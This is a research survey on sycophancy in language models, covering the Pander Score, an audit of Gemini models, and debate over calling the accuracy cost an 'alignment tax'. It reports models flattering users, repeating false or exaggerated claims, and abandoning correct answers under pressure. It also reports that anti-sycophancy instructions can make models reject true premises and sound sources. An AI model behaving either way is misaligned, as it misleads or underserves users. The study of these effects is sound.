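Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tried to remove this ambiguity. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims that expressed different degrees of belief but contained no new evidence, then measured how far each model's answer moved with the user's opinion. LLM judges estimated how confident the user and the model each sounded, as a probability. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

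logit(model's confidence) = a + b × logit(user's confidence)

The logit of a probability p is log[ p / (1 − p) ]. The Pander Score is the average slope b times 100, so a model that ignores the user's opinion scores zero. If the user's confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 90%, a model that scores 20 goes from 50% confidence to about 61%, and a model that scores 70 goes from 50% to about 82%.

These are the scores of six leading models in August 2026. In the conversational prompts, the user mostly asks about the claim. In the task prompts, the user takes the claim for granted and asks the model to produce something, such as a report.

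| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Claude Fable 5's deference score in conversation is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a modern assistant can go through alignment training without learning to echo its users' opinions. But all 18 models in the full test deferred more when they had a task to complete than they did in conversation. That fits Okumura's finding that models rarely question the evidence when someone wants help with a proposal. Botas and colleagues excluded tasks where deferring is harmless, such as writing one side of a debate, and kept only those where accuracy seemed important.

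The exact task scores depend on the judge. The two judges' scores for each model differed by 6 to 34 points, but the ranking of the models was much more stable.

In one example, a user asked for a sign that contained an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it to the range that published research supports. Both signs were usable, so being helpful didn't require repeating the error.

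A low Pander Score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, since one that repeated the same false claim to everyone would also score zero. Botas and colleagues also didn't measure how warm the models sounded. Their results show that developers can largely avoid deference in conversation, but not whether making Claude Fable 5 warmer would reduce its accuracy.

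## What did the 2026 audit of Gemini models find about agreement and truthfulness?

The audit found that more sycophantic answers from Gemini models tended to get worse ratings for truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.40, and that one short instruction removed most of the sycophancy. But an LLM judge rated the answers without checking any facts, so the ratings don't show how much accuracy the models lost.

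Keough, an independent researcher, published *The Granularity Gap* in 2026 and later revised it heavily. The paper extends the term "alignment tax" from training to inference time. Its first version defined the tax as a loss of factual accuracy when a model shows "social compliance". One reason to question the name is that Keough compared answers only among finished models, without an unaligned model as a baseline.

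### How the audit worked

Keough sent 350 prompts to eight Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The prompts fall into seven categories and test whether the model will go along with something it should resist, such as an inflated self-image, a faulty argument, a false assumption or an unethical plan. In one prompt, the user claims to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wants to hear that it is a breakthrough. Keough began with ten sample prompts per category and had Claude 4.5 Opus write the rest.

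Every model answered the prompts under three conditions: with no added instruction, with a short instruction against sycophancy, and with a longer protocol that made it reason about the request first. This would have produced 8,400 answers, but retries and extra sampling raised the total to 8,830.

The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight models in the audit. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and the clarity of any refusal. It also judged, yes or no, whether the model had challenged the user. On all three scales 1 is the best score, so a higher truthfulness score means a less truthful answer.

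Without an added instruction, average sycophancy was 3.27 on prompts that sought praise and 1.72 on prompts about unethical plans. The model that answered the "Blellow" prompt called the user a visionary and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci. The judge gave this answer a 5 for sycophancy but also concluded that the model had challenged the user.

Mismatches like this one gave the audit its title. The verdict explains only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores, and 1,658 answers (18.8%) passed despite scoring 3 or more. Keough concedes that much of the gap exists because refusing a request is different from not flattering the user. Most of the categories contain no harmful requests, so a verdict about refusal measures little there. Keough also didn't test any safety filter that a company uses.

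### The correlation

Keough measured the link between sycophancy and untruthfulness with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. To calculate it, we rank the answers by each score and compare the two rankings. If no scores are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. Suppose four answers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for sycophancy and 1, 3, 2, 4 for untruthfulness. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Tied answers share their average rank, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

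Over all 8,830 answers, ρ was 0.40. It was higher in each new generation:

| Generation | Answers | Average sycophancy, no instruction | ρ, all conditions | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 2,340 | 1.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3,225 | 2.64 | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 3,265 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Keough concludes that sycophancy itself came back down after generation 2.5 while its link with untruthfulness kept getting tighter.

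Because 94% of the answers tied at the best possible truthfulness score, the correlation depends on the other 6%, or about 530 answers. With so many ties, and given how the sycophancy scores were spread, ρ could have reached only about 0.5 even if those 530 answers had been exactly the most sycophantic ones. A ρ of 0.40 is therefore a closer association than it looks, though it concerns a small share of the answers.

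### Correlation and the size of the loss

A rank correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses, since it ignores how far apart the scores are. Here are two invented sets of four answers, with the percentage of false claims in each answer:

| Sycophancy score | False claims, set A | False claims, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 90% |

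In both sets, ranking the answers by sycophancy gives the same order as ranking them by errors, so ρ is exactly 1. But from the least to the most sycophantic answer, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points in set A and by 89 in set B. The drop in set A would be a minor concern, while the drop in set B would make the model close to useless whenever it flattered someone.

The correlation can also change while the error rates stay the same. Suppose a model makes an error in 20% of its sycophantic answers and 2% of the others. If 50 out of 1,000 answers are sycophantic, ρ between being sycophantic and containing an error is 0.23. If 300 are sycophantic, ρ is 0.32. This probably doesn't explain the rise from generation 2.0 to 3.0, since the two were about equally sycophantic without an instruction. Still, a ρ of 0.50 instead of 0.30 doesn't show that the loss of accuracy from agreement grew by two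 thirds.

Measuring the loss requires tasks with a known right answer. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that uses such tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 67.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. It passed only 36.0% when the user gave plausible but wrong advice. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of that 31.4-percentage-point loss. The benchmark measures performance directly, though sycophancy may not explain the whole loss.

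### Why the two scores might rise together

Some of the correlation is built into the scales, because one mistake can count on both. If a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and the model agrees, the judge penalizes the answer for sycophancy because it gives in to the user and for untruthfulness because the claim is false. To test whether flattery leads a model into further errors, the judge would have to exclude the user's own claim and count only the false statements that the model added to support it.

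Differences between the prompts could also produce a correlation. On a prompt that pushes a false claim, a model can fail on both scales, while a prompt that asks for approval of a moral view may contain no fact to get wrong. Mixing the two kinds makes the scores rise and fall together. When Keough compared prompts instead of individual answers, ρ was 0.47, so differences between prompts matter. The warmth experiments avoided this problem by asking both versions of each model the same questions.

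The judge gave all its scores for an answer in a single call. When people rate several qualities at once, they often let one impression influence all their ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. Similarly, a judge that has just described an answer as shameless flattery may be more likely to mark it down for truthfulness. Keough acknowledges that the audit can't separate such an effect from a real link in the models' behaviour.

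Other research shows that scores given together affect one another. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), four open-weight judges rated answers for three qualities on a scale from 1 to 5, much like the scales in the audit. When the judges rated all three qualities in one call, their scores matched the ones they gave when rating each quality alone only 61% to 72% of the time. Random variation can't explain this, because repeating the same call gave the same score at least 98% of the time. But the experiment doesn't show that rating the qualities together moved their scores closer to each other, which is the effect that would inflate Keough's correlation. The judges were also much smaller than Gemini 3.0 Pro.

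*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for a halo effect in the scoring of student essays. A first comparison suggested that LLM judges showed at least as much of it as trained human raters. When both used the same marking scheme, the LLM judges showed no credible excess, and the question remains open. Even if they show no more of it than people do, that isn't very reassuring, because people show halo effects too.

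The judge's truthfulness scores are doubtful because it had no reference answers and didn't search for evidence, so it could mark down only the errors it recognized. On a small sample that people also rated, the judge's scores were 0.51 points higher than theirs for truthfulness and 0.45 points higher for sycophancy. Some of the 94% of answers with perfect truthfulness scores may therefore contain errors that the judge missed. The true correlation would be lower than 0.40 if those errors were mostly in blunt, confident answers, and higher if they were mostly in flattering ones.

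In human ratings, the correlations between sycophancy and untruthfulness ranged from 0.08 to 0.37, all below the judge's. This is consistent with a halo effect having inflated the judge's figure, but 73 answers are too few to be sure.

### How many independent answers?

Keough's statistics treat the 8,830 answers as independent, although the same 350 prompts produced all of them. If a prompt is especially good at drawing out flattery, it will tend to do so from every model, and each extra answer to it adds less new information. The usual correction is

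effective sample = N / [ 1 + (m − 1) × ICC ]

where m is the average number of answers per prompt, here about 25. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. Keough found it to be 0.171, so the denominator is about 5.15 and the effective sample is about 1,716. The reported intervals should be roughly 2.3 times as wide.

With that correction, the interval for ρ would run from about 0.17 to 0.42 for generation 2.0 and from about 0.43 to 0.57 for generation 3.0. These intervals still don't overlap, and the correction is probably too large for a single generation, in which each prompt appears fewer times. The increase from generation 2.0 to 3.0 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a steady rise is weaker, because the interval for generation 2.5 would overlap both of the others.

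The rise could still come from the judge instead of the models. It scored every answer three times, and its votes agreed much less on generation 3.0 (a kappa of 0.49) than on the earlier generations (0.88). Keough thinks the newer models' flattery is subtler and harder to grade. If the judge's uncertainty about an answer pushed both scores the same way within a call, the correlation would rise even if the models were wrong just as often.

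### The instruction experiment

The short instruction told the models not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs. It worked better than the longer protocol:

| Added instruction | Average sycophancy | Answers that challenged the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 87.66% |
| Short instruction | 1.16 | 99.90% |
| Longer protocol | 1.42 | 99.39% |

Measured above the lowest possible score of 1, the short instruction removed 87% of the sycophancy and the protocol removed 65%. On prompts that fished for praise, the short instruction cut the average score from 3.27 to 1.28. These effects are large, and unlike the correlation, they come from an experiment in which Keough changed the instruction and kept the prompts and models the same. Because adding a sentence or two to the system prompt removed most of the sycophancy, it can't be a fixed property of the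 trained model.

The short instruction's advantage over the protocol is less certain. It appeared in seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.0 Flash. Keough suggests that a long protocol lets a model rationalize, so it turns the user down and then makes up for it with apologies and praise. But longer answers also tended to get higher sycophancy scores, and Keough didn't control for length.

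The difference between the two instructions also looks smaller with a second judge, DeepSeek V3, which rescored about 600 of the answers. The Gemini judge's sycophancy scores were higher than DeepSeek's by 0.42 points without an instruction, 0.19 with the short instruction and 0.35 with the protocol. If those differences held for all the answers, DeepSeek's average would be about 1.8 without an instruction and close to 1 with either instruction, and the gap between the two instructions would shrink from 0.26 to about 0.1. The judges' scores were also less closely related for answers under the protocol, with a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.70 for the short instruction.

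These results are all sycophancy scores. The instruction described almost exactly what the judge was scoring, so a model could score well by changing its tone. Only a fact check could show whether its answers also became more accurate.

### Users who are right

Every prompt in the audit contains something the model should resist, so a model that objected to everything its users said would get a nearly perfect score. Without prompts in which the user is simply right, a challenge rate of 99.9% doesn't show whether the short instruction gave the models good judgement or made them object indiscriminately.

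Models don't seem to be contrary by default. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, without telling them to be sceptical, on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations. The requests in each pair were identical except that one contained a faulty premise. The models wrongly objected to only 24 of 4,400 valid requests and caught about half of the faulty ones.

Instructions of that kind can make models dismiss good information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested system prompts meant to reduce sycophancy on two versions of GPT-5.6 and on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model a claim that contradicted its usual answer and attributed the claim either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. In half of the questions, the model's usual answer was wrong and the claim was correct. The system prompts warned only about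 users, but the models also became less willing to accept claims from trustworthy sources. The drop in acceptance of users' claims and the drop for trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found another side effect of instructing models not to be sycophantic. With the instruction, models dropped a correct answer for the user's wrong one up to 6.5 percentage points less often. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, the instruction also turned about a fifth of their correct answers into expressions of uncertainty.

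These side effects matter because most users aren't pushing a false claim. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 real questions to chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. They therefore score a method as

overall score = 0.13 × V_false + 0.87 × V_true

where V_false and V_true are its average marks, from 1 to 5, on questions with false and true premises. Suppose an instruction raises the first mark from 2 to 5 but lowers the second from 5 to 4.5. The overall score falls slightly, from 4.61 to 4.57, even though the model now handles false premises perfectly.

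In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the methods that caught the most false premises usually did worst on true ones, and simply asking the question gave the best overall score. Many of these methods have a model check each premise, and the researchers traced the problem to that step. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of false premises but accepted only 33% of true ones. On questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, it did much better with web search, rejecting 94% of false premises and accepting 76% of true ones.

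Training against sycophancy can have the same drawback. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to keep their correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B then gave in 33 percentage points less often, but was also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, the same training made the model less likely to give in and more likely to correct its mistakes. However, Ma and colleagues found the trade-off on three of the four datasets for each of the three models that became less sycophantic overall.

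Keough's short instruction may well lead Gemini models to raise unjustified objections too. An audit could measure this by pairing each prompt with a version in which the user is right, as *RPCBench* does, and counting the unjustified objections. Without that test, the fall from 2.21 to 1.16 is good evidence that the instruction reduces flattery but only weak evidence that it makes the models more useful.

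### What Keough withdrew, and what survives

The first version of the audit relied on human raters who seemed to agree well with one another (kappa = 0.71). Keough has withdrawn that figure because the released data don't reproduce it. It apparently came from an early draft that used 18 answers and three raters, after Keough had excluded a fourth who didn't agree with any of the others.

The remaining human evidence is weak. Five people, including Keough and three of Keough's relatives, rated 73 answers. Their agreement with one another averaged a kappa of 0.52 on whether an answer challenged the user and only 0.21 on the five-point sycophancy scale. The judge agreed with them fairly well on the yes-or-no question, with a kappa of 0.78, but only nine of the 73 answers counted as sycophantic, and the judge missed three of them. Keough now says readers may ignore the human ratings entirely.

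Keough also dropped a claim that the Gemini judge scored generation 3.0 more leniently, which an earlier version of the audit's limitations section had treated as evidence that the judge was biased towards Gemini models. The pattern came from pooling two batches of answers collected at different times. In the batch that covers all three generations, the judge was about half a point stricter than DeepSeek V3 on each, so changes in its strictness didn't cause the differences in sycophancy between generations.

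The most important change is to how the paper describes the tax. The first version claimed that accuracy "degrades" when models are socially compliant, and that sycophantic models confabulate. The revised version claims that social compliance and lower accuracy occurred together in one evaluator's judgements, and Keough states that any stronger claim would need an independent measure of factual accuracy.

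That narrower finding holds, as does the large effect of the short instruction on sycophancy scores. Sycophancy also still jumps in generation 2.5 when Keough compares the generations prompt by prompt. Three additional judges rated 1,200 of the answers and also scored refusal and sycophancy quite differently, which supports the finding that they are different things. The rise in the correlation from 0.30 to 0.50 is probably a real pattern in the Gemini judge's scores, but it isn't yet evidence that newer models lose more truthfulness by agreeing with their users. Keough has released the prompts, the answers and the judge's written reasoning, so other researchers could fact-check the 530 or so answers that lost marks for truthfulness, along with a sample of those that didn't.

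## Should the factual cost of agreeable answers be called an alignment tax?

The accuracy a model loses by agreeing with users should be called an alignment tax only to the extent that alignment training increases the loss. Base models also follow users' false claims, so alignment training doesn't necessarily cause an aligned model's errors under social pressure. The few direct comparisons have mixed results on whether alignment training makes models more likely to abandon correct answers. Using the same term for lost ability and flattery also hides a difference in incentives, because customers usually dislike the first but may like the second.

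### The case for the name

*The Granularity Gap*, by Keough, extends the term "alignment tax" to answers that lose accuracy by accommodating the user. The main argument for doing so is that the training that makes assistants pleasant can also cause this loss. In the warmth experiments, five models made more errors after training on friendlier answers. Sharma and colleagues found that a 52-billion-parameter assistant became more sycophantic in its feedback and its answers to questions during reinforcement learning, but they found no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes. According to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), instruction tuning made every tested model in Google's PaLM family more likely to repeat users' opinions. The paper suggests that the training data may not teach models to tell an opinion from an instruction.

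Human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than many researchers assume. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose makers had published a version from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

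SFT is also alignment training, so this result mostly places the cause at an earlier stage of alignment. Other AI models wrote much of the SFT data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models' preference training may have influenced it. But OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, which is not alignment training.

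Two other arguments for the name are that users bear the loss of accuracy and that ordinary benchmarks don't detect it. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, while Keough measured almost the same average sycophancy in both (1.43 and 1.42 on the five-point scale). A team that looked only at the science scores would see steady progress and miss the lack of improvement in sycophancy.

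These reasons justify measuring the loss, but they only weakly support calling it an alignment tax. GPT-3 also misinformed users by repeating popular falsehoods, and most benchmarks didn't detect that either. But that problem came from the base model, and alignment training reduced it.

### Failed alignment, or its price?

Christiano used "alignment tax" for what is lost by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the truth, so a model that confirms their wrong guess isn't doing what they want. On this view, the error is a failure of alignment, and better alignment would remove it.

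Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, give the most developed version of this view. They call sycophancy a boundary failure between social alignment, which includes politeness and empathy, and epistemic integrity, which means staying grounded in evidence and correcting the user when necessary. An answer is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

- The user has expressed or implied a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
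- The answer moves towards it.
- That move makes the answer less sound, for example by dropping a correction or a needed caveat.

Suppose a user writes, "I've put two years into this business plan and I know it can't fail," but the plan omits some costs. A reply that recognizes the effort and then points out those costs is kind without being sycophantic. If the model doesn't mention them because the user sounds invested, the reply is sycophantic, even if every sentence in it is true. The same goes for the business proposals in Okumura's experiment that left out warnings about cause and effect. A test that counts false statements would miss both omissions.

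So far Li and colleagues have tried their rule on only 48 examples, and the last condition requires a lot of judgement. Their account is also partly compatible with the idea of a tax. They describe social alignment and epistemic integrity as usually compatible goals that conflict when keeping rapport means not challenging the user, and a developer who rewards rapport in those cases gives up accuracy.

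The objection would also exclude losses that researchers already call an alignment tax. Users want correct translations too, yet researchers readily apply the term to InstructGPT's loss in translation. In language model research, the term usually covers any loss a training procedure causes, including losses that a better procedure would avoid. And if a developer trains a model on the preferences of people who reward agreement, a model that agrees too much has learned those preferences quite well.

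The objection does show that the word "tax" can mislead, because it suggests that a developer could preserve accuracy by aligning the model less. That was true of InstructGPT's translation, but the better remedy for sycophancy may be more alignment training, aimed at honesty. Claude Fable 5's low Pander Score shows that an aligned assistant needn't defer to users in conversation.

### Errors that an instruction might prevent

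In the audit of Gemini models, a short instruction removed most of the sycophancy. Keough concludes that susceptibility to flattery is "an alignment artifact" that developers can address when they deploy a model. If one instruction restores the right behaviour, the model hasn't lost the ability to produce it.

That is correct, but researchers have never limited the term "alignment tax" to permanent losses. On DROP, a few worked examples restored the score of InstructGPT's supervised version, but people who supplied none still got worse results. Users who don't know they need to tell a model not to flatter them also get worse answers.

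Leike measures a tax in extra computing, which suits this case better than asking whether ability was lost. A few added sentences of instruction take almost no computing to process, so if they fully restored accuracy, the tax would be close to zero. But Keough didn't check facts, and Leike's measure would also have to count any correct information that the instruction made models dismiss.

### Subtracting the base model's drop

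The most serious objection is that Keough's audit has no unaligned baseline, so it can't show how much of the models' sycophancy came from alignment training. Liu's formula for repeated answers has no such baseline either.

Researchers could fill this gap by testing an aligned model and its base version on the same questions, each with a neutral prompt and a socially loaded one. The loaded prompt might add the user's false belief or a sentence about feeling sad. The measure would be

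extra drop = (aligned, neutral − aligned, loaded) − (base, neutral − base, loaded)

Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Loaded prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Base | 80 | 75 | 5 |

The extra drop is 7 points. But there is no tax under the original definition, which subtracts the score after alignment from the score before, because the aligned model is more accurate in both conditions. The difference is −10 points on neutral prompts and −3 on loaded ones, so social pressure reduces alignment's gain from 10 points to 3.

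A customer choosing between these two models is better off with the aligned one, even for conversations full of false beliefs. The 7 points matter more to the developer, who might be able to keep the whole bonus. If the aligned model had scored 72 on loaded prompts, the extra drop would be 13 points. There would then also be a tax of 3 points under the original definition, because the aligned model would give users less accurate answers than the base model.

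The extra drop can be misleading when the two versions start at different accuracies, because a model that starts at 90% has more correct answers to lose than one that starts at 80%. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) deals with this by using only questions on which both versions favour the correct answer under a neutral prompt.

Loaded prompts can also lower accuracy just by mentioning the wrong answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, added the sentence "One of the listed options is B" to multiple-choice questions. This sentence moved models at least half as far towards B as a professor's statement that B was the answer did. A fair neutral prompt should therefore also mention the wrong answer, without endorsing it.

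### Influence without a changed answer

Accuracy can hide how strongly a user's claim affects a model. De Marez and colleagues measure a model's lead for the correct answer as

S = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Let S be the lead with a neutral prompt, S′ the lead under pressure, and Δ = S′ − S the shift. Then

S′_tuned − S′_base = (S_tuned − S_base) + (Δ_tuned − Δ_base)

The last bracket is the extra drop on this scale, with the sign reversed. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a user's claim lowers that lead by 1.5, so the model switches to the wrong answer. The tuned version has a lead of 4, and the same claim lowers it by 3. The tuned model's lead fell twice as far, but the model still answers correctly.

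De Marez and colleagues compared 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that tuning mainly increased the top answer's lead over the next-best one. Large tuned models usually resisted false claims better than their base versions, but tuning could make small models worse at this. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the lead roughly 2 to 20 times as large. The base models they tested already moved towards users' claims and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, so some deference comes from pretraining.

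Accuracy is the better measure of an alignment tax because users get the answer, not the probabilities behind it. The size of the shift in those probabilities is still a useful warning, since the same claim could change the answer to a question where the model's preferred answer has a smaller lead.

### Why base models are hard to test in conversation

Yang and colleagues nearly make the two-by-two comparison. The table shows sycophancy, in percent, for the base model and the finished one. The first row covers mathematical and medical questions on which the model started with a correct answer and the user then objected. In the second, the model could agree or disagree with the user's opinion, so 50% would be neutral. The third averages several signs of excessive support in personal advice, such as accepting a questionable premise.

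| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| Excessive support in advice | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

All three models became better at keeping correct answers and much more agreeable on everything else. Taken at face value, this means alignment training reduced sycophancy where agreeing would have made answers less accurate, and increased it elsewhere.

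Other experiments, however, provide good evidence that post-training adds a tendency to give way in conversation. When Yao and colleagues replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", three base models mostly kept their answers, while the post-trained models gave up more than half of those they had favored by the smallest margins. When the user's reply named a wrong option instead, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

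Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found much less sycophancy in most base models than in their tuned versions. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and wrong worked examples. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one about 5,950 times, and the base version only 11 times. These are counts rather than rates, and a base model that answered fewer questions correctly at the start had fewer chances to switch.

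The results conflict partly because a base model isn't built to hold a conversation, and may write the user's next message or invent a new question instead of answering. Yang and colleagues had to filter out such responses, and the remaining ones may not be typical. Yao and colleagues avoided most formatting problems by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, but they still had to exclude one base model from the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter. A single letter is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in the long, warm replies where people usually encounter sycophancy.

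Putting sample conversations in the base model's prompt would make its answers more usable, but Askell and colleagues used such prompts as a mild method of alignment, so the prompted model would no longer be an unaligned baseline. Using the SFT version as the baseline would solve the formatting problem but leave out any sycophancy that SFT had added.

Even an ordinary base model may already be partly aligned. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, with about 5,580 switches in the base version and 3,680 in the tuned one. Its makers used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may have passed on some of those models' habits.

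The warmth experiments' comparison of warm and cold models avoids these problems, because both versions could hold a conversation. But it measures the accuracy a model loses when it is made warm. A developer could align a model without making it especially warm, so that loss isn't the same as the alignment tax.

### Side effects on other values

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, also extend the term, applying it to shifts in a model's other values when someone trains or prompts it to change one of them. They compare each model before and after the change, but they count any linked shift as a tax, whether good or bad.

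Their dataset has 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value and an action. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after the change, and Chen and Shen convert the ratings into shifts in ten broad values, such as security and hedonism. They then calculate R, the rank correlation between the shifts in each pair of values across situations. The overall tax is

tax = √(sum of R² over all pairs) / √(number of values)

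A high tax means that changing one value tends to change others too. In the prompting experiments, two models shifted towards security by similar amounts (0.07 and 0.08) but had taxes of 0.15 and 0.11.

These taxes are small. Chen and Shen presumably left out each value's correlation with itself, because including it would bring the total to 1. If so, the reported range of 0.09 to 0.15 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.03 to 0.05 between two values.

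This measure wouldn't show whether agreeableness makes answers less accurate, because it covers judgements about values, not facts, and squaring the correlations removes their sign. The tax could be equally high whether training made a model more or less honest in the situations where it became kinder. "Side effect" would be a clearer name for what the measure captures.

### A cost that users may prefer

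A model that loses ability through alignment training gives customers a reason to choose a less aligned one, but a model that agrees with customers may attract them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

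They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Those who got approval rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

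Approval seems to have mattered more than tone. In another experiment, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how people rated the answers' quality or whether they would return. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so they don't seem to have knowingly traded accuracy for comfort. People who can't tell that answers are less accurate are unlikely to switch to a competitor for that reason.

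The experiments probably exaggerate how much people prefer flattery to honest advice. According to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the disapproving model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked unfair criticism rather than honesty, and there was no balanced version for comparison. Participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody tracked whether they came back. The conversations concerned personal conflicts, so they don't show that people prefer a chatbot that gets facts wrong. A programmer whose code fails will notice the error much sooner than someone who gets bad advice about a friend.

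Still, the difference in incentives affects what developers are likely to fix. They have a commercial reason to find and repair a loss in coding or mathematics, but less reason to remove flattery that raises ratings and brings users back, unless it becomes as obvious as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.
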